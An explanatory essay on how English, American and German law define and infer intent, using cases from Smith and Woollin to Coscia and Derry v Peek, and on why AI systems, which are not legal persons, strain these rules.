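# How the law determines intent, and what happens when the actor is an AI system

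## What the law means by intent

In law, a person intends a result when they act in order to bring it about. Many legal systems also treat a person as intending a result they did not aim for but knew was practically certain to follow. Intent can decide whether a killing is murder or manslaughter, and whether a false statement is fraud or a mistake. Judges and legislators developed the rules for human beings and later adapted them to companies. AI systems now write to strangers, run code and make purchases with little supervision, and they cause some harms that no person chose.

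### Conduct, fault and proof

Most crimes combine forbidden conduct, the *actus reus*, with a required state of mind, the *mens rea*. The *actus reus* includes a result, such as a death, where the offence names one. Prosecutors must usually prove both parts, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for harm involving AI, explains. The conduct must be voluntary. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), which many US states have adapted for their own criminal statutes, excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep. Fault is a separate question of what the person meant, knew or should have noticed.

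In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and a conviction can mean prison. In a civil case the injured party sues, usually for money. One punch can lead to both, but the standards of proof differ. American prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report 2 First Draft* quotes the classic reason, that people going about their ordinary affairs need to know that no government can convict them without convincing a fact-finder "with utmost certainty". English judges tell jurors that they must be sure, and *Are you sure?*, by McKeown, Keane and Stares, reports survey evidence of a serious risk that jurors take this to mean absolutely certain. A civil claimant need only show that her account is more likely true than not, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence.

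Intent has to meet whichever standard applies, and courts infer it from what people do and say because nobody can observe it directly. Some critics have argued that the gravest offence should not require an intention to kill because such an intention is too hard to prove. The Law Commission, the statutory body that proposes law reform in England and Wales, replied in its Consultation Paper 177, in the mid-2000s, that English courts were already convicting 80 to 90 people a year of attempted murder, which requires an intention to kill.

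### Intent, motive and desire

In everyday speech, "he meant it" can refer to a person's aim, his reason for having it, or his wish that it come about, but lawyers distinguish the three. Motive is the reason behind the aim, and it rarely affects guilt. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes the 1960 English case of Smith, in which a man bribed a mayor because he hoped to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. The bribe was his means of exposing corruption, and people intend their means as well as their ends.

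A person can intend a result without wanting it. In Mohan (1976), Lord Justice James described intent as a decision to bring about the offence, so far as the accused is able, whether or not he wanted the consequence. The usual example is a dentist's patient, who may dread having a tooth pulled but still intends it. A person can also intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss, but kills his target, intended the killing as fully as one who fires from across a table. Otherwise, as Ashton observes, people could attempt crimes with impunity as long as success was unlikely.

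### The levels of fault

The *Model Penal Code* sorts fault into four levels. The definitions matter enough to set out closely:

- A person acts *purposely* when it is his "conscious object" to cause the result.
- He acts *knowingly* when he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- He acts *recklessly* when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and so departs grossly from the way a law-abiding person would behave.
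- He acts *negligently* when he should have been aware of such a risk, and his failure to notice it departs grossly from reasonable care.

Knowledge differs from recklessness in how probable the actor thinks the harm is, while recklessness differs from negligence in whether he noticed the risk. Proof of a higher level satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute names no level, the prosecution must show at least recklessness.

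Two further rules in the Code cause trouble in practice. The first is that a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not exist. This covers much of what lawyers call wilful blindness, where someone suspects the truth and avoids confirming it. The second is that a person can normally be at fault without knowing that his conduct is illegal. Just Security gives copyright and export controls as exceptions, where a US statute may require that the accused acted "willfully", meaning that he knew he was breaking the law.

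Strict liability is below all four levels because the prosecution does not have to prove fault. The accused can be convicted even after taking every care. The Code limits strict liability to minor offences and to statutes whose drafters plainly meant to impose it.

English law has no comparable statutory scale for murder. Judges have been reluctant even to define intention for jurors, and Lord Bridge advised leaving the matter to the jury's good sense. Textbooks distinguish direct intent, which is purpose, from oblique intent, which concerns side effects. Under the House of Lords decision in Woollin, jurors may find oblique intent only if they are sure that death or serious harm was a virtual certainty and that the defendant realised it. Even then, they are not required to find it. Lawyers still argue over whether foresight of a certainty is a kind of intention or only evidence of it.

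In an example from the Law Commission, a man leaves caustic chemicals on a site where he knows children play as soon as he has gone. He has nothing against the children, but removing the chemicals would cost money. If he realised that a child was virtually certain to suffer serious burns, a jury may find that he intended serious harm. That is enough for murder, because English law requires an intention either to kill or to cause serious harm. An actor's purpose can also count against a finding of intent. Ashton cites a father who throws his child from a burning house, certain that the fall will injure the child and that the fire would kill. Some writers would say that he does not obliquely intend the injury, because he acts to save the child from harm.

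German law sets a lower threshold for intent. Its term for intent, *Vorsatz*, covers purpose, certain knowledge and *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it. Someone who foresees the same possibility but seriously trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. A person can accept a result in this legal sense without welcoming it. In a well-known 1955 case, two robbers gave up a plan to choke their victim with a leather belt because they feared it would kill him. They tried a sandbag instead, but when that failed they went back to the belt. The Federal Court of Justice held that they had intended his death, although they would have much preferred him to live.

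*Dolus eventualis* resembles recklessness, but the English case of Shimmen shows how they differ. A martial artist aimed a kick as close as he could to a shop window to impress his friends, and broke it. He said he had tried to eliminate as much of the risk as possible. This showed that he was reckless, because he had seen a risk and taken it. A German court would ask whether he seriously trusted in his own skill. If he did, he lacked intent and would not be punished, because German law does not punish negligent damage to property.

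The meaning of "intent" varies between legal systems. In the *Model Penal Code*, "intentionally" means only "purposely". In England, intent can also include results the actor foresaw as virtually certain, and in Germany it can include results the actor accepted as possible.

### One bombing, four states of mind

Ashton borrows the Law Commission's example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. Suppose the aircraft belongs to an airline, the bomb goes off and the passengers die. In every case below, his motive is money and only his attitude to the deaths changes. The American column follows H2O's *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, an open casebook's text of the Code's homicide provisions. The English column follows the account of current law in the Law Commission's *Murder, Manslaughter and Infanticide* (2006) and *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation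 Paper* (2026).

| What the bomber has in mind | Model Penal Code | English law | German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has insured the passengers' lives and wants them dead | Purpose: murder | Direct intent: murder | Purpose: intentional killing |
| He has insured his cargo, and knows that the passengers are practically certain to die | Knowledge: murder | Oblique intent: the jury may convict of murder | Certain knowledge: intentional killing |
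| He sets the timer for after landing, and knows that a delay could keep passengers aboard | Recklessness: manslaughter, or murder if he shows extreme indifference to life | Recklessness: manslaughter | Intentional killing if he accepts the deaths, negligent killing if he seriously trusts that they will not happen |
| He sets the timer for after landing, and a delay never crosses his mind | Negligence: negligent homicide | Manslaughter, by a dangerous unlawful act or by gross negligence | Negligent killing |

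Under German law, an intentional killing is murder if it involves any of several listed features, such as greed or the use of means dangerous to the public.

Under the Code, someone who wants the deaths and someone who only knows that they will happen commit the same offence. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives a more sympathetic example of a killer who knows but does not want the result. A campaigner for children's rights blows up a factory that uses child labour, practically certain that the night guard will die but wishing that he would not. The difference between purpose and knowledge matters more for other kinds of liability, such as aiding someone else's crime. Just Security notes that American law typically requires the person who aids a crime to have the purpose of seeing it succeed.

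The usual definitions of knowledge can wrongly exclude someone who doubts that his method will work. If the bomb has a 50% chance of failing, the man who plants it to collect the insurance on his cargo is not practically certain that anyone will die. Read literally, neither the Code's definition nor the Woollin direction covers him, although both would if the bomb were reliable. In 1993 the Law Commission proposed asking what he knows would happen *if he succeeded* in his other purpose, and Ashton takes up the same correction. It looks right, because a bomber's doubts about his equipment seem a poor reason to call him less of a murderer.

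The systems differ most on the man who knows that the flight may be late. Under the Code his crime is manslaughter unless his recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life. The Institute's commentary does not define where extreme indifference begins. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong quotes the commentary as leaving jurors to judge whether the recklessness "can fairly be assimilated to purpose or knowledge". The insurance counts heavily against him because the article that H2O reproduces presumes extreme indifference when a killing happens in the course of arson, and the Code's definition of arson includes causing an explosion to destroy property for the insurance money. The prosecutor therefore starts with a case for murder, though jurors may reject the presumption.

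In England the same man commits manslaughter, however reckless he was. The Law Commission acknowledged in Consultation Paper 177 that this left England in a small minority of countries influenced by the common law. It proposed to treat killing with a "couldn't care less" attitude as second-degree murder, but to exclude people who miscalculated the risk, like Shimmen. In its 2006 report it instead proposed a test based on awareness of a serious risk of death, which the Government did not enact. In June 2026 the Law Commission again proposed dividing murder in two. First-degree murder would require an intention to kill, and second-degree murder an intention to cause serious injury. Reckless killing would remain manslaughter. The consultation closed on 30 September, and the Law Commission's project page, *Law of homicide* (2026), gives 2028 as the date for the final report.

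English law currently requires very little proof of state of mind to convict the man who never thinks of a delay. Causing death by a crime that any reasonable person would see as dangerous is manslaughter. The 2026 proposals would also require that he intended some injury or was reckless about it, so he would no longer be guilty of that form of manslaughter. Prosecutors would then have to prove gross negligence, including a duty of care, a serious and obvious risk of death, and conduct that was "truly exceptionally bad".

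Finally, suppose he carefully checked that the aircraft was empty but killed a stowaway nobody could have expected. He would not be guilty of homicide under the Code, because criminal homicide requires at least negligence. He would still be liable for the explosion and the fraud.

### The civil counterpart

In American civil law, a person intends a harm if they aim to cause it or know that their act will cause it. In the leading case, five-year-old Brian Dailey moved a lawn chair in a back garden in July 1951, and Ruth Garratt, who was about to sit on it, fell and broke her hip. She sued for battery, the intentional infliction of harmful contact. The trial judge accepted Brian's account that he had moved the chair to sit on it himself and had then tried to push it back under her. The judge found that he had not meant to injure her or play a prank, and dismissed the claim.

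In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), the Supreme Court of Washington sent the case back to the trial judge. Although Brian had not wished to hurt Garratt, he had the intent that battery requires if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. His age mattered only as evidence of what he knew. The court also quoted a limit on this rule, that an actor who realises he is creating "a very grave risk" may be negligent or reckless but does not intend the contact. The trial judge then found that Brian did have the required knowledge and awarded Garratt $11,000. The Supreme Court of Washington affirmed the award in 1956.

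Under section 8A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of civil liability, an actor intends a consequence if he desires it or believes it is substantially certain to result. The Restatement (Third), reproduced in a CALI casebook, keeps both tests but states them separately, which makes it easier for a court to rely on one alone. The actor often does not have to intend harm. In Vosburg v. Putney, an old Wisconsin case still taught in most courses, a schoolboy kicked a classmate's leg without meaning to hurt him, and the court held him liable for battery and for a grave injury that nobody could have foreseen.

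The certainty test gives odd results when an actor repeats a small risk many times. *Intentional Harm*, a chapter of a torts casebook, describes a manufacturer who knows that one soda bottle in every 100,000 will explode. Over a year's production, injury is as certain as it was in Brian's case, yet few people would say that the company intends it. A comment in the Restatement (Third) would avoid this result by limiting the test to harm that the actor knows will befall a particular person or a small, localised group. But that limit is drawn for convenience, since the manufacturer is as sure as the child was that somebody will be hurt.

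### What intent does

*The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, identifies three uses of intent in the courts. One is to decide whether an act has legal effect at all. In Lucy v. Zehmer (Virginia, 1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. American statutes on electronic contracts go further and recognise agreements that software concludes without human review. In those cases, the intent comes from the decision to use the software.

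The law also uses intent to grade blame. In the bombing example, the passengers die in every version, but the offence ranges from murder to negligent homicide depending on the bomber's state of mind. Gervais and Nay conclude from these uses that intent is a "functional construct", a tool for assigning responsibility rather than a description of anyone's mind. That describes contract law well but is less convincing for serious crime. Zehmer would have lost even if every judge had believed he was joking, provided he had hidden the joke well enough. But a jury that believes the bomber never thought of the passengers cannot convict him of killing them purposely or knowingly.

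Intent's remaining function is to widen liability. A negligent person already has to pay for the harm he causes, but *Intentional Harm* lists what a claimant gains by proving intent. The claimant's own carelessness is no defence, a court may add punitive damages, and the wrongdoer cannot escape a debt for "willful and malicious injury" by going bankrupt. Intent can also make the wrongdoer liable for harm that was not foreseeable. In Baker v. Shymkiv, a 1983 Ohio case, trespassers dug a trench across a couple's driveway, and the husband died of a heart attack after an angry confrontation with them. The state's supreme court held that harm from an intentional trespass need not be foreseeable for the victim to recover.

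Proving intent can hurt a plaintiff, however, because many insurance policies exclude injuries that the policyholder caused intentionally. When a six-year-old boy pushed a girl and broke her elbow, a New York court avoided the exclusion by calling the fracture the unintended result of an intentional act. She needed the push to be deliberate for the boy to be liable, but the insurance would cover the injury only if he had not intended it.

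### Language models, AI agents and legal persons

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to predict how a given text will continue. It produces its output one fragment at a time, and developers train it further so that the continuation is a useful reply. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and a model can have trillions of them. Nobody writes its answers in advance. Just Security notes that the same input may produce different outputs, and that even developers often cannot explain or predict a model's behaviour.

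An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with little step-by-step direction. Most today are built around a language model. Other software lets the model use tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back to it, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or something stops it. The term can be confusing because in law an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and can bind the principal by doing so.

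Neither a language model nor an AI agent is a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and duties and answer for its conduct in court. Legal persons can be non-human, and the *Model Penal Code* counts corporations as persons where relevant. Gervais and Nay point out that the law of several US states allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight, but the legal person is the company, not the system. Ashton follows earlier writers in using "AI-crime" for conduct by a system that would be criminal if a human had done it with the necessary state of mind. Despite its name, an AI-crime is not a crime, and the system cannot be a defendant. A prosecutor has to find a person or a company whose own conduct and state of mind make up an offence.

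## How courts infer intent from behaviour

Prosecutors must prove what was in a human defendant's mind, often without a confession. At a murder trial in the early 1980s, the judge told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and look inside. They had to infer his intent from what he did, what he said and the surrounding circumstances.

### From evidence to a finding

English judges draft their directions to juries from a manual, the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), which the College last updated in March 2026. One of its examples is a punch that broke someone's facial bones. The charge is causing grievous bodily harm with intent, and the defendant says that the blow was accidental and not very hard. The reasoning has four steps:

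1. The judge tells the jurors which state of mind the offence requires, and when. Here it is an intention to cause really serious injury at the moment of the blow.
2. The jurors decide what happened. The victim describes "a really hard crack" and reports what the defendant said before and after it. A doctor thinks that the injuries required severe force.
3. From the facts they accept, the jurors work out what the defendant was trying to do.
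4. They consider whether the defendant's account could still be true, and convict only if they are sure of the intent.

In the third step, no single fact has to be conclusive. Lord Simon, a senior English judge, said that circumstantial evidence works "cumulatively, in geometrical progression, eliminating other possibilities". Suppose one accidental blow in ten lands that hard, and one in ten follows a threat. If force and threats are unrelated, only one accidental blow in a hundred has both. But if drink makes people both clumsy and abusive, more accidental blows will have both, so the evidence is weaker. The Compendium tells judges to have jurors examine each strand of evidence separately before combining them, and to warn them against guesswork. The judge should stop the case if no reasonable jury could exclude every realistic possibility consistent with innocence.

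### What behaviour can show

The case against Jim Smith involved several kinds of evidence. It reached the House of Lords, then the highest court for English criminal appeals. One evening in March 1960, Smith was driving through Woolwich in south-east London with stolen scaffolding clips in his car. A policeman who knew him, Leslie Meehan, told him to pull over, but Smith accelerated. Meehan clung to the car for about 130 yards, then fell under an oncoming vehicle and died. *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1961) records the evidence in detail.

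The best evidence of Smith's aim was how he responded when Meehan held on to the car. Witnesses saw the car speed up and zigzag, and one thought he saw a hand trying to push Meehan off. Someone who adjusts their behaviour whenever a result is in doubt, and stops once it happens, is probably aiming at that result. But this showed only that Smith wanted Meehan off the car, not that he wanted or even foresaw a serious injury. Smith also had an innocent explanation for the swerving, the weight of metal in the back.

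Smith's motive, his attempt at concealment and his own words also left his intent unclear. He told the police that he "didn't want him to find the gear", which explains why he fled but gives no reason to kill. He then dumped the clips in a side street, as a thief might whether or not he had meant to hurt anyone, and returned to the scene, where an officer heard him say, "I only wanted to shake him off." Smith denied saying it, although it would have helped him as well as hurt him, because he would have been admitting one purpose while denying a worse one. Lies are ambiguous too, and English judges warn jurors that people also lie out of panic or shame, or to protect someone else.

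Threats made before the event are harder to dismiss as excuses than explanations given afterwards. In *Regina v Ransford Delroy Nedrick* (Court of Appeal, 1986), the prosecution said that Nedrick had a grudge against a woman and had threatened to "burn her out". He poured paraffin through her letterbox and set it alight, and her 12-year-old son died. Nedrick told the police that he had only wanted to wake her up and frighten her. The grudge and the threat connect him to the fire, but they are consistent with an intent to frighten the family as well as an intent to kill.

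Planning can show that the defendant had thought about the danger. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1974, Mrs Hyam had set fire to the house of a woman she thought was about to marry her former lover, and two children died. She had first made sure that he was not inside. Viscount Dilhorne thought that this precaution, together with what she knew, would have led any reasonable jury to find that she intended serious harm. The absence of a plan proves much less, because a person can form an intention at the moment of acting.

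A person's choice of a lethal weapon usually leaves little doubt about intent, but the person has to realise what the weapon is about to do. In Moloney (1985), the defendant and his stepfather had been drinking when the stepfather challenged him to see who could load and fire a shotgun faster. Moloney shot him in the head from about six feet, and told the police, "I didn't aim the gun." The House of Lords held that whether this was murder depended on whether Moloney had realised where the gun was pointing. If he had, the jury could only conclude that he meant to kill, even though he loved his stepfather and had planned nothing. If he had not, the crime was manslaughter.

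Repetition makes an accident less plausible. When George Joseph Smith stood trial in 1915 for drowning his wife in a bath, the judge let the jury hear that two other women he had married had died in the same way. Three such deaths were very hard to explain as accidents. Repetition is weaker evidence of purpose when the act has an ordinary reason, as when a courier repeatedly delivers parcels for paying customers.

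### From natural consequences to virtual certainty

Between 1961 and 1998, the test English judges used for inferring intent changed from what a reasonable person would have foreseen as likely to what the defendant himself foresaw as virtually certain. Jim Smith's trial judge used the earlier test. He told the jury that a man is presumed to intend the natural and probable consequences of his acts, and that they could infer Smith intended serious harm to his victim, Meehan, if any reasonable person would have realised it was likely. The jury convicted Smith of capital murder, and the judge sentenced him to death.

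The Court of Criminal Appeal substituted a manslaughter conviction, because the jury should have considered whether Smith himself had realised the danger during those ten seconds. The House of Lords restored the murder conviction. Viscount Kilmuir said that once the jury was satisfied that Smith had deliberately done something unlawful to someone, "it matters not what the accused in fact contemplated". Otherwise a defendant might avoid a murder conviction by saying that he had never thought about the consequences.

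Kilmuir relied on Philpot (1912), in which a man had strangled his wife. The jurors told the judge "unanimously and emphatically" that Philpot did not realise the consequences of what he was doing. The judge reminded them of the presumption and asked them to reconsider, and they convicted him of murder. The case reflects badly on the rule, because jurors use an inference to find out what someone was thinking, and these jurors had already decided that.

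Many trial judges reportedly ignored the Smith ruling, and Parliament reversed it in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. Since then, English courts have not had to infer that a person intended or foresaw a result merely because it was natural and probable. They must decide from all the evidence what the person actually intended or foresaw. The practical change is smaller than it may seem because, as Ashton notes, the more obvious a result is, the harder it is to believe someone who denies foreseeing it.

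Section 8 made the defendant's own mind decisive but did not say how likely a foreseen result had to be. At Mrs Hyam's trial, the judge told jurors it was enough if she knew that death or serious injury was "highly probable". The Lords upheld her conviction by three to two, but the three in the majority gave different tests: high probability, probability, and a serious risk. Lord Bridge later warned that, under the last test, a driver who overtakes on a narrow lane, aware of a serious risk of hitting a cyclist, would be close to committing murder.

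In Moloney, Lord Bridge held that foresight of consequences belongs "not to the substantive law, but to the law of evidence". Jurors may infer that a man intended a result from the fact that he foresaw it, but foreseeing a result is different from intending it. He also thought the likelihood of the result had to be "little short of overwhelming" before it would prove intent. His example was a fugitive who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester. Boarding it shows that he intends to go there, because he is all but certain to arrive.

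Lord Bridge then suggested that juries consider whether death was a "natural consequence" of the act, and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. The Lords reconsidered these questions within a year, in Hancock (1986). Two striking miners had pushed a concrete block off a bridge, killing the driver of a taxi that was taking a colleague to work. They said they had hoped to block the road and frighten the colleague. The Lords held that the suggested questions were misleading because they did not mention probability, and a death may follow naturally from such an act without having been likely. Lord Scarman explained that the more probable a result is, the more likely it is that the defendant foresaw it, and, if he foresaw it, the more likely that he intended it.

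In *Nedrick*, the Court of Appeal turned these rulings into a direction for juries, which the House of Lords adopted with small changes in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge said that awareness of a "substantial risk" was enough for intent. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter because this test did not clearly separate intention from recklessness. Lord Steyn accepted that, under the stricter test, a terrorist who gives a warning may be guilty only of manslaughter if the bomb kills the officer sent to defuse it, though a judge could still impose a life sentence.

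### What English jurors hear now

In most trials the judge still leaves intention undefined, or explains it only as acting to bring about a result. The Woollin direction is for unusual cases in which the defendant says he was trying to do something else. The London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's note on a 2004 appeal records the Court of Appeal's view that the direction was designed to help the prosecution, although it sounds like a protection for defendants. Without it, jurors who doubted that the defendant had meant any serious harm could not convict him of murder.

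The Compendium's model, based on a fire like Nedrick's, gives jurors up to four questions:

1. Are we sure that he intended to kill or to cause really serious injury? If so, he is guilty of murder.
2. If not, are we sure that death or really serious injury was virtually certain unless something unexpected happened?
3. Are we sure that he realised this?
4. Given those answers, are we sure that he did intend to kill or to cause really serious injury?

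If the answer to the second, third or fourth question is no, he is not guilty of murder.

Lawyers disagree about the last question, whether jurors should find that the defendant intended the harm. Jurors who reach it are not sure that he was trying to hurt anyone, but are sure that he knew serious harm was coming. It is hard to say what further fact about his mind they should look for. Lord Steyn wrote in Woollin that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result", which would make the question unnecessary. Yet he kept wording that permits jurors to find intention without requiring it, and replaced "infer" with "find". An inference leads from one fact to another, while jurors might "find" intention simply by deciding that this state of mind counts as intention.

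In Matthews and Alleyne (2003), the Court of Appeal returned to the question of whether foresight of a virtual certainty is intent or only evidence of it. A group had thrown a student off a bridge into a river, and the student, who could not swim, drowned. The court held that such foresight is still only evidence of intent, but conceded that there was little to choose between the two views, and upheld the murder convictions.

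The fourth question lets a jury acquit someone like the father who throws his child from a burning house. The objection is that jurors get no test to apply, so two juries could agree on every fact and reach opposite verdicts. A separate defence for people who act to prevent a greater harm would deal with the father's case more openly.

### Presumptions in America, acceptance in Germany

American judges may not tell jurors to presume intent either, though in the United States the limit comes from the Constitution. In Sandstrom v. Montana (1979), the defendant admitted a killing but argued that a personality disorder and alcohol had kept him from doing it purposely or knowingly. The judge told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that this instruction was unconstitutional, because jurors could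 have taken it to mean that they had to find intent or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. The state must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. In Francis v. Franklin (1985), the Court held that such an instruction is unconstitutional even if the judge adds that the defendant may rebut the presumption. Jurors may still infer intent themselves if the facts support it.

German prosecutors who rely on *dolus eventualis* must prove that the accused accepted a possible death, which is no easier to observe than purpose. In February 2016, two men raced their cars along Berlin's Kurfürstendamm at night, running several red lights. One of them entered a junction at about 160 kilometres an hour and hit a car that had a green light, killing its 69-year-old driver. The Berlin Regional Court convicted both racers of murder in 2017.

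The Federal Court of Justice overturned the convictions in 2018, partly because the trial judges had found that the men accepted a death only as they entered the junction, when it was already too late to avoid the crash. A state of mind that arises after the fatal conduct cannot make that conduct intentional. The trial judges had also paid too little attention to the danger the drivers themselves faced, which mattered because a driver who might die in a crash has a strong reason to trust that it will not happen.

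At the retrial, the judges found that the driver who caused the crash had recognised the danger earlier and carried on because he wanted to win. He had also foreseen that the front of his car would hit the side of another, a collision much more dangerous for that car's driver than for him. The Federal Court of Justice upheld his murder conviction in 2020. It overturned the other racer's murder conviction because the evidence did not show a joint decision to kill, and the Berlin court later convicted him of attempted murder. Extreme danger was strong evidence of acceptance, but the judges still had to explain why this driver had not just trusted in his luck.

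### When ignorance is deliberate

A person can also try to avoid guilty knowledge. In United States v. Jewell (1976), a man drove into the United States from Mexico with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. Someone he barely knew had offered him $100 to deliver the car to Los Angeles. He said he had known about the compartment but not what was in it. The trial judge told jurors they could convict if his ignorance came solely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly importing the drug. Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented because the instruction left out both safeguards in the *Model Penal Code*'s rule: the defendant must be aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and must not honestly believe otherwise.

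The Supreme Court adopted a stricter test in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a civil case about a deep fryer. A Hong Kong manufacturer bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for American patents but did not tell him about the copying. Its chief executive knew that products for foreign markets usually carried no American patent markings. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Indifference to a known risk is not enough. The manufacturer met both requirements, and its failure to tell the lawyer about the copying was especially damaging because it is hard to see an innocent reason for it. Kennedy dissented again, alone, and argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge.

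English judges also distinguish between deliberately refraining from inquiries and neglecting to make those that a prudent person would make. Lord Devlin, then a trial judge, called this a "vast distinction". The Compendium's suggested direction lets jurors treat a defendant's deliberate failure to inquire as evidence of knowledge, but doesn't tell them that it is the same as knowledge.

### Reading purpose from a business

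Proving that a company knew its customers were criminals is often not enough to convict it, because the prosecution may have to prove that the company meant to help them. Just Security compares two American prosecutions in which the outcome depended on the company's intent.

Backpage was a classified-advertising website that the Department of Justice called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. The department seized it in 2018 and charged seven people, alleging that they intended to promote or facilitate prostitution. According to the indictment, staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from ads before publishing them, taught advertisers how to get past the site's own rules, and limited the number of reports sent to a child-protection organisation. When the competing site Craigslist closed its adult section, Backpage tried to win that business. Backpage's chief executive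 pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of conspiring to facilitate prostitution, but convicted the co-founder Michael Lacey only of a money-laundering offence.

In 2014, federal prosecutors charged FedEx with carrying drugs for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that it kept shipping after warnings from drug regulators and Congress, and even after some pharmacy operators were arrested and convicted. But FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge asked to hear from two federal drug agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy.

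Just Security identifies three differences: how detailed the help was, whether it was useful mainly to criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them. All three bear on whether the conduct would make sense if every customer were honest, as delivering parcels would. A moderator could even use a list of prostitution code words to block ads, but Backpage's staff removed the incriminating language and ran the ads. The FedEx case is still weak authority, because prosecutors dropped it without giving a reason and no court ruled on what the company intended. The Supreme Court's ruling in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) is stronger support, though it concerned civil liability for terrorism. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and providing a generic service to people who misuse it does not normally meet that standard.

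### Intent in the design of a program

In United States v. Coscia (2017), a federal appeals court found evidence of a trader's intent in the software he had commissioned. Michael Coscia traded commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell goods later at a price fixed now. The charges included spoofing, which American law defines as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it. High-frequency traders legitimately cancel most of their orders, so the crime depends on what the trader intended when he placed them.

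Coscia's programs might place a small order to sell slightly above the market price, followed by large orders to buy. The large orders made demand look strong and pushed the price up until someone accepted the small order. The program then cancelled the large orders and did the same in the other direction, all within a fraction of a second. Coscia made about $1.4 million in less than three months.

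The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would work "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The code was consistent with his testimony. It cancelled the large orders after a very short time, when the small order was complete, or when somebody began to accept a large one. The last rule is the most revealing, because a trader who wants to buy is normally pleased to find a seller. The results also fitted the design, since about 36% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago exchange went through, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

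Coscia argued that other traders also use orders that cancel automatically. The court replied that those traders want their orders to be filled unless a condition occurs, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid being filled. It upheld his convictions and three-year prison sentence. The court did not have to decide whether the program intended anything, because Coscia had asked for the behaviour and Park could describe the request. If a program had learned the same tactic from market data, prosecutors would have had neither the instructions nor the deliberate design to rely on.

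### Intent as what conduct conveys

Judges in contract cases look at the same kinds of evidence for a different purpose. In Lucy v. Zehmer, Zehmer said he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm to Lucy for $50,000. The two men had been drinking in Zehmer's restaurant in December 1952 when he wrote out the agreement on the back of a bill, and he later said he had been "high as a Georgia pine". But they had discussed the sale for about 40 minutes, and Zehmer had rewritten the first draft, changing "I" to "we" so that his wife could sign too. The next day, Lucy arranged for his brother to put up half the money, and then hired a lawyer to check the title.

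In a criminal trial, facts like these would help jurors decide whether Zehmer had meant to sell. The Virginia court did not need to settle that, because Lucy did not hear Zehmer tell his wife that it was a joke. Parliament removed the reasonable-person test from the English law of murder in 1967. The test is less objectionable in this contract case, because the buyer had relied on appearances that the seller created. If Lucy had known that Zehmer was joking, there would have been no contract.

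## When deception requires intent, and what changes when a chatbot speaks

When Zehmer sold his farm, it did not matter whether he was secretly joking, because the buyer could judge him only by his words and conduct. A buyer who claims that a seller deceived him often has to prove more. Some rules require that the seller lied or did not care whether his statement was true. Others require only carelessness, and a few cover any statement that is likely to mislead, even if the speaker was honest. Chatbots make these differences more important because they can produce false statements that no person wrote, read or believed.

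### Why an honest mistake is not fraud

The English law of deceit, the civil wrong of causing loss by a fraudulent statement, comes from *Derry v Peek* (1889). It is still good law, as LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek* confirmed in a March 2026 update. In February 1883, the directors of a Plymouth tramway company issued a prospectus inviting the public to buy shares. The prospectus said that "one great feature" of the venture was its right, under an Act of Parliament, to use steam power instead of horses. But the Act allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board refused consent except for certain stretches of track, the company failed, and Peek sued five directors.

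Each director explained why the prospectus had seemed true to him. Wilde, a barrister, thought the Board had in practice already agreed, because it had seen the plans without objecting. Moore relied on what the company's solicitors had told the directors. Derry knew about the condition but said he did not think of it when the prospectus came out. The trial judge believed them all. The Court of Appeal held them liable anyway, because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief.

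The House of Lords reversed that decision. Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". By "careless" he meant indifferent, not merely negligent. Someone who is indifferent to whether a statement is true has no real belief in it, so the test is whether the speaker honestly believed what he said. His motive is irrelevant, so a person who knowingly says something false commits fraud even if he means no harm.

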